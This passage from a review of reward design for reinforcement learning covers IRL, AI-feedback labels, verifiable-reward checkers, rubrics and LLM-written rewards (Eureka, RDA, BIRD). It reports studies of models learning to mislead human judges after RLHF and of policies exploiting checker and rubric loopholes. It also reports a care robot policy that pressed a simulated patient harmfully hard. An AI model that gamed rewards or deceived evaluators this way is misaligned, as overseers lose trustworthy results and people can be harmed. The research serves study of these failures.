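Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the loop altogether. Their method, LFIRL, begins with a *diffusion policy*, a form of behaviour cloning that learns to turn random noise into expert actions through small corrections. Each correction points in the direction in which the expert's probability rises. In the maximum-entropy model, the log-probability of an action equals Q(s, a) − V(s), up to scaling and a known reference term. Here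 Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of the state. Since V(s) does not depend on the action, the slope of the log-probability also gives the slope of Q. Three steps follow:

1. Fit a network for Q to these slopes, and compute V from it.
2. Choose an offset b(s) for each state and add it to both Q and V, because the slopes do not determine it.
3. Fit the reward to r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

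Suppose an expert's steering angle in some situation is normally distributed around 10°, with a standard deviation of 2°. With a scale of 1 and no reference term, the slope of Q at angle a is −(a − 10)/4, so Q = −(a − 10)²/8 + b. Q is 2 lower at 14° than at 10°, whatever b is.

The offset changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential-based shaping with a potential of −b. LFIRL therefore has the same ambiguity as earlier IRL methods. It resolves this ambiguity by favouring offsets that keep rewards small and make the value of final states zero.

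The table gives average running times in hours for three of the six tasks. LFIRL's times include training the diffusion policy.

| Method | Small maze | Kitchen | Hand turning a pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 1.38 | 9.55 | 4.83 |
| Single-loop IRL | 9.76 | 18.42 | 18.52 |
| Fastest earlier method on the task | 1.38 | 3.33 | 3.79 |
| LFIRL | 0.43 | 1.87 | 1.71 |

LFIRL's rewards also had the highest average correlation with the true rewards, at 0.77, compared with 0.69 for single-loop IRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Single-loop IRL was the slowest method on every task, so having fewer loops does not necessarily make a method faster.

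LFIRL outputs a reward, so training a new policy on it still requires a full run of reinforcement learning, which the timings do not appear to include. Although the method saves computation, it still depends on experts' time, as its results got worse when Chen and colleagues removed half or three quarters of the demonstrations.

### Preference labels from language models

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). People write a short list of principles, and a language model reads two answers and picks the one that better follows a given principle. A reward model then trains on these choices as it would on human ones. The AI labels covered only harmlessness, and people still supplied the labels for helpfulness (*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, 2025).

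*RLAIF vs. RLHF* is the best-known direct comparison of AI and human labels. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those of a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. For harmlessness, 88% of the AI-label model's answers were rated harmless, compared with 76% of the human-label model's. Combining both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

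The averages hide large differences between subjects. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5's preferences on mathematics problems were right 55.55% of the time, barely above chance. Labelling in several stages raised this to 80.0%, while the cost per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Current models are far better at mathematics than GPT-3.5, but a labeller can still judge tone well and correctness poorly.

Later work found a larger advantage for human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset and added more pairs filtered in different ways. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

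A second experiment shows where the human advantage came from, because only the labels from people using AI tools clearly helped. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes written by a language model on what a good answer needed raised the improvement to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and strong language models as well raised it to 3.2. The same annotators labelled a different subset of the data under each condition, and reward models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand. The 0.4-point improvement could therefore be noise, and unaided people may have been hardly more useful than unaided models.

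### Images and game events

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses AI labels to train robots. A vision-language model receives two images from the robot's attempts and a written goal, such as folding a cloth. It first describes and compares the images, then picks the one closer to the goal or gives no preference. A reward model learns from these choices, and the policy trains on its output, much as in PEBBLE. Comparing images avoids the noisy scores that vision-language models often produce when they rate one image at a time. The researchers took their upper-bound labels from the benchmark's own reward function, so the study does not measure the gap between AI and human labels. A single image also cannot show what happened earlier in the attempt.

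*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to get a dense reward for NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. The game describes many events in short text messages. Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages and picked the event that looked better for a player. A reward model fitted to these choices then rewarded the policy whenever a message appeared, with less reward for repeated messages. Running Llama 2 at every step would have taken far too much compute, but the reward model was small enough to run throughout training.

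A policy trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Opening doors and finding stairs bring few points at first but lead to more later, and the language model had already learned from its training text that they are useful. The experiment did not compare this reward with human preferences. The combined reward led to an unintended solution in a task that required finding a character called the Oracle. The policy learned to make its own character hallucinate, so that it could see the Oracle without going there.

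### Copied errors

The main objection to AI labels is that a reward model trained on them learns the labeller's mistakes. With AI labels, people influence the reward only through the instructions they give the labeller and what it learned from human text.

How serious this is depends on whether the errors are independent, because averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones, as with ensembles of reward models. If a labeller is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five judgements is right 84% of the time. But if it errs whenever the worse answer is longer, all five judgements are wrong in those cases, and so are any further labels it gives.

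Human labels also contain errors, including a preference for long answers. People can correct an AI labeller without labelling everything themselves. When Liu and colleagues gave the language models similar examples that people had already judged, the resulting reward model scored 0.9 points higher than with the models' unaided labels, but most of the gap to human filtering remained. AI labels therefore seem a good substitute for human labels when a sample of human judgements confirms them, but risky if nobody has checked.

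### More data, larger models, more thinking

Doubling the number of labels rarely comes close to doubling their benefit. Under the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The extra labels would cost about $300,000 at $1 each, or $3,000 at $0.01 each.

More data does not always improve a reward model. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version of their dataset, the new model did no better than the original. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The amount of human checking mattered more than the number of pairs, although benchmark scores are only weak evidence of how a reward will perform in training.

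Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, avoided paying for labels by using votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers. The results depended on what they tested:

- Detection of deliberately flawed answers improved with more data at every model size.
- Recognition of correct answers improved consistently only in the largest model. The smallest did not improve on any of these tests, and the middle one got worse on some.
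- Prediction of subjective preferences showed no improvement with more data at any size.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the voters and the people behind the subjective tests wanted different things, especially in style. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and on only 57% of the others. More training mostly improved accuracy on the others, so the model relied less on length, while some of the subjective tests continued to favour longer answers. This mismatch may be why the smooth curves that Aouad and colleagues found did not appear here. Their labels all came from one model, so the labels did not mix different people's preferences about style.

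Forum votes were still a useful starting point. On one mathematics test, the largest model reached 69.9% after training on 7,000 ordinary preference labels, and 77.2% if it had first trained on the votes. Training on 800,000 ordinary labels without the votes gave 79.4%, so the free votes provided most of the gain that came from a roughly hundredfold increase in labels.

A reward model can also use more computation for each judgement. JudgeBench tests this with pairs of answers to difficult questions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and by Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scores each answer without writing out its reasoning.

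| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 81.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Reward model, 8 billion | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |

Thinking longer helped most with reasoning and code, where a judge can work through the problem, and less with knowledge, since a model cannot derive a fact it lacks. Repeating a judgement was less effective than thinking longer. For J1, a family of judge models in Liu and colleagues' comparison, taking the majority of 32 judgements raised accuracy on questions with correct answers by 2.7 points for the small model and 0.8 for the large one. The gains on human preferences were 0.3 and 0.7 points.

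### Results that people cannot judge

Buying more labels is of little use if the evaluators cannot tell which result is better. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need help from models once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. Researchers study this situation by choosing tasks with known answers and denying evaluators either the answers or the time to find them.

Demonstrations help least with tasks that no human can do, because nobody can demonstrate them. A learned reward can sometimes extrapolate beyond its demonstrations, as T-REX's did in most of its Atari games, but the researchers could tell where it had failed only because the games have scores.

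Training on human comparisons can make a model's errors harder for people to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After training on rewards based on human preferences, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the texts and 18 on the programs.

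One remedy is to have models help the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two language models argued for opposing answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the judges could have understood the story if they had been given it, and the models could support their claims with verified quotations, so disputes may be harder to settle when no human can follow the arguments.

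A capable model may also generalise beyond its labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, and the strong models usually became more accurate than their labellers. But when the task was to predict human preferences, they closed only a small part of the gap in accuracy between training on weak labels and training on correct ones. This result is not very encouraging for learned rewards, since a reward model has to predict human preferences.

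Intrinsic rewards don't depend on anyone judging the result, so they keep working when nobody can. A novelty reward can lead a system to results that no person would have tried, but someone still has to decide whether those results are good. Majority voting does favour particular answers, but it made the model settle on its mistakes when He and colleagues tested it on problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong.

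## Written rewards again: automatic checkers and code from language models

The case for learned rewards began with the premise that people cannot write down what they want as a reward function. Writing reward functions has since become much easier. A short program can grade millions of answers, and a language model can draft a batch of reward functions in minutes. This should help more with tasks like the hunger-and-thirst grid, which need only good hints, than with driving.

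### Automatic checkers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model using rewards from a program that checks its output. In mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a known one. In coding, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe for the language model Tülu 3 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach.

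Mathematics and code suit this method because success depends only on the output, and checking the output takes far less work than producing it. Solving x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 may take a page, but a program can quickly confirm that x = 3 is a solution by substituting it into the equation. Essays have no comparable test. Someone still has to supply the answers or tests, which He and colleagues expect to become prohibitively expensive as models approach the limits of human expertise.

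A checker's reward is sparse, since each solution gets one number at the end, and often the model can learn nothing from it. With groups of eight answers, GRPO makes no update when all eight get the same reward. If the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when p is 50%, but 43% when p is 10% and 92% when p is 1%. It is also 92% when p is 99%, so problems stop being useful once the model has mastered them. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found that the rewards from checkers that score only the outcome saturated in this way and stopped providing a training signal.

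### When the checker is wrong

Checkers can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. A rule that compares text may reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, and a set of tests may pass a faulty program. On one set of competition problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

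If these errors strike at random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − (share of right answers rejected) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

J is 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the language model. Training should still move in the right direction as long as J is positive, only more slowly. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, so tolerance for reward errors depends on the model.

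Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In a controlled arithmetic task, a policy trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a clean checker. Another loophole worked only half the time, and the policy did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, as with the learned reward that overrated a single railway crossing.

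The reward curve cannot reveal such a loophole, because it rises whether the model learns to solve the task or to exploit the loophole. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during training are generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. The paper's correction uses audits, which separately judge whether some of the answers are correct.

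Even with a proof checker, someone must write part of the goal. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

### Rubrics

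Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. A language model judges whether the criterion holds, and the reward is

(weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for mentioning dehydration and 2 for not giving a wrong dose. An answer that says when to see a doctor and gives no dose scores 7 of the 10 points, or 0.7. Adding a wrong dose and a line about dehydration raises the score to 0.8, although it makes the answer more dangerous.

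Rubrics are partly written and partly learned, because the criteria are text but a trained model applies them. Language models now often write the criteria too, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes. A rubric can fail because its criteria are flawed or because the model misapplies them, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

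They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubric. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Typical errors were crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or implied a point without stating it.

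A stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. In medicine, panel models that used the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

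One possible reason is that the rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on criteria that reward an answer for containing something and 8.6% on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. A writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, that the panel consists of models, and that they trained each configuration only once. Still, the rubrics resemble the driving rewards, which also gave too little weight to what should be avoided.

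*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. In this model, reward hacking means that training raises the bias instead of the quality. *Rubric Dropout* makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit by removing a random subset of its criteria at each step, and removing 30–50% works best. Dropout cannot add a missing criterion. Rubrics that change during training can, but according to *RubricArmor* they adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced.

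### One round of Eureka

For robots, a language model can write the whole reward function as code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a simulated environment, without its reward. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions, each built from named parts such as distance to an object or speed of rotation.
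2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. The task's own score, such as the success rate, ranks the policies, and the reward behind the best policy survives.
4. The language model receives a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

Each search has five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so choosing a final reward could involve training as many as 400 policies. The process automates the trial and error that human designers use and runs it on a larger scale.

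*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one such round, with eight candidates instead of 16, for a robot arm that has to press a button. All eight programs ran without errors, and the policies trained with them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. The language model then received data on how the best reward's terms for reaching, centring and pressing had changed, and revised the code.

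Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. However, Eureka selected its rewards by the same score used for the comparison.

That score also limits the method, because Eureka searches for hints towards a goal that someone else has specified. In the corridor, it would discard the bonus of 0.5 for each step to the right, since the policy trained on it never reaches cell 4, but it could keep a bonus of 0.1. For 20 of the 29 tasks, the score was a flag for success, so the search would ignore anything that the definition of success left out.

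### A visual judge in place of the task score

A humanoid robot that has to deliver a package shows the problem. The instruction asks it to stand behind the package, stay in contact and push it to a target. Eureka's rewards got the package there, but the robot threw it. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the task score with a vision-language model that watches the policy. Their method, RDA, went through the following round:

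1. GPT-5 split the instruction into seven subtasks, including placing both hands on the back of the package and pushing it forward, and wrote candidate rewards with a term for each.
2. One resulting policy leaned its torso against the package and pushed it that way.
3. GPT-5 examined images of the attempt, scored the hand-placement subtask 0.5 out of 1, and identified the weak hand contact.
4. It reworded the subtask to require contact with both hands, and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact values.

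If the left hand's contact is 0.9 and the right hand's is 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the lower value is 0.1, so pushing with one hand now earns a tenth of the forward reward. Over the whole search, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. The package was already reaching the target early in the search, so someone looking only at the success rate would have had no reason to continue.

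The table gives averages over 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop: instruction followed | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: instruction followed | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Handwritten dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The visual judgement accounts for most of the improvement. On two of these tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka raised the instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82. But a different OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, assigned those scores from videos. A weakness shared by the two models, such as an inability to detect how hard a robot is pressing, would affect both the search and its evaluation.

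### Six methods under one protocol

Many methods resemble Eureka and RDA, but their published results are hard to compare because each team used its own tasks, models and budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that expresses 14 such methods as settings of a single program. The researchers ran six of them on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and within each group of tasks every method used the same learning algorithm. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four and ran on two of the four groups of tasks.

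REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards instead of only the best one, did best in three groups and came second to RDA in the fourth. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than one would expect with a tenth of the budget.

The researchers then switched on 30 design choices one at a time, across nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version;
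- giving the language model summarised feedback;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

The other 26 choices, including advice on reward engineering in the prompt and many of the researchers' own ideas, had no clear benefit. With 30 tests at the usual 95% confidence level, about one useless choice would look helpful by chance, so one of the four apparent benefits may not be real.

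Combining simple choices worked better. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 combinations on four tasks and arrived at ERA-U, which uses a visual judge. ERA-S is the same except that it ranks rewards by the benchmark's own reward. ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, even with the development tasks left out.

A further test measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward. On ten robot-arm tasks, this distance fell significantly over the search in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not produce better policies. The search found rewards that trained well but did not recover the reward the benchmark's designers had written.

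The experiments also show that testing the reward code costs more than writing it. An average search used about 1.5 million tokens, or roughly $7 at the earlier assumption of $5 per million. A search on the humanoid tasks also took about 24 hours on an H200, a data-centre processor.

### High scores and a painful scratch

To see whether high scores meant good behaviour, two people rated 257 video clips for how fully the robot had completed its task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

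| Tasks | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (caring for a patient) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different explanations. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark, probably because the videos often did not show whether the tool was touching the patient. On HumanoidBench, they gave lower ratings because the benchmark rewards upright forward movement that does not resemble walking. The researchers confirmed this by writing policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place and still earned a comparable reward.

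The most worrying policy was meant to scratch a simulated patient's itch. It earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kN, about the weight of 300 kg. The benchmark's reward included terms for contact force, but they evidently did not prevent this. The policy scored low on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent patients' preferences.

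Both raters were study authors who knew its purpose but not which method had produced each clip. They agreed fairly well on completion (correlation of 0.83) but less on whether the behaviour looked natural (0.54). The Assistax correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. The backward hopping and the 3 kN force are stronger evidence than the correlations because they don't depend on anyone's rating.

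On policies with high benchmark scores, the vision-language judge's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people's ratings. This is a problem for methods like RDA, because the judge was least reliable at distinguishing good policies from very good ones, which these methods must do near the end of a search.

### Written terms with fitted weights

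Designers can also use people's judgements to set the weights in a written reward. Shi and Knox (2026) propose a three-step procedure in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*.

First, the designer lists the aims of a task and keeps asking why each one matters until the answers are fundamental. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, so the aim becomes to minimise travel time, measured in seconds.

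Second, an algorithm removes redundant variables. If distance and speed determine trip time, the reward can include either trip time or both distance and speed. Given a map of causes and a cost for measuring each variable, the algorithm finds the sufficient set of variables with the lowest total cost.

Third, people compare invented outcomes, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose a wet cell on the walk to work is as bad as some number of extra steps between 0 and 16. The first question is whether the walker would take 8 extra steps to avoid it. A walker whose true figure is 4.2 answers no to 8, yes to 4, no to 6 and no to 5, so four questions narrow the range to between 4 and 5. With more terms, the algorithm still chooses questions that cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half.

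This is much more efficient than comparing whatever clips a policy happens to produce, but it assumes consistent answers. If the walker mistakenly says no to 4, the true figure is permanently excluded, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula allows for such mistakes. No experiments have tested the framework yet, and its guarantees hold only if the terms are right. One of Shi and Knox's examples uses peak acceleration as a proxy for collisions. A car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian may then score worse than one that hits the pedestrian at a steady speed.

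### Code and learned rewards compared

People can read code and correct it. In a program, the feeding robot's mistake of using a signed difference instead of a distance would be a missing absolute value, which a reviewer could find and fix by changing one line. Code also runs quickly in thousands of parallel simulations, where Lee and colleagues think large reward models require too much computation.

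But reading a reward's code does not show how a policy trained on it will behave. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes five levels of assurance: the reward has the right format, it runs, it matches the instruction's meaning, the trained policy behaves well, and some structural guarantee holds. BIRD's automatic checks before training cover only the first two. The corridor's bonus for stepping right would pass both and look sensible to most readers.

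Reward code also depends on what the system can measure. RDA could require contact with both hands because the simulator reports the contact of each hand. A robot in a real kitchen may have only a camera, which makes a learned progress reward more practical. Even in a simulator, the words of a task description have to be translated into measurable quantities. The same review points out that keeping an object stable could refer to its orientation, the contact force or its visible motion.

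The premise that people cannot write down what they want is therefore better supported for goals than for hints. When there is a reliable test of success, a language model can now write hints that often work better than an expert's. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the test alone may be enough. For medical advice or patient care, the written criteria still left out or underweighted things that people care about, and separate judgements of the resulting behaviour were needed to reveal this. The experiments with Eureka, RDA and BIRD did not include rewards learned from human comparisons, so it is unknown how much human time each approach needs to reach the same quality.
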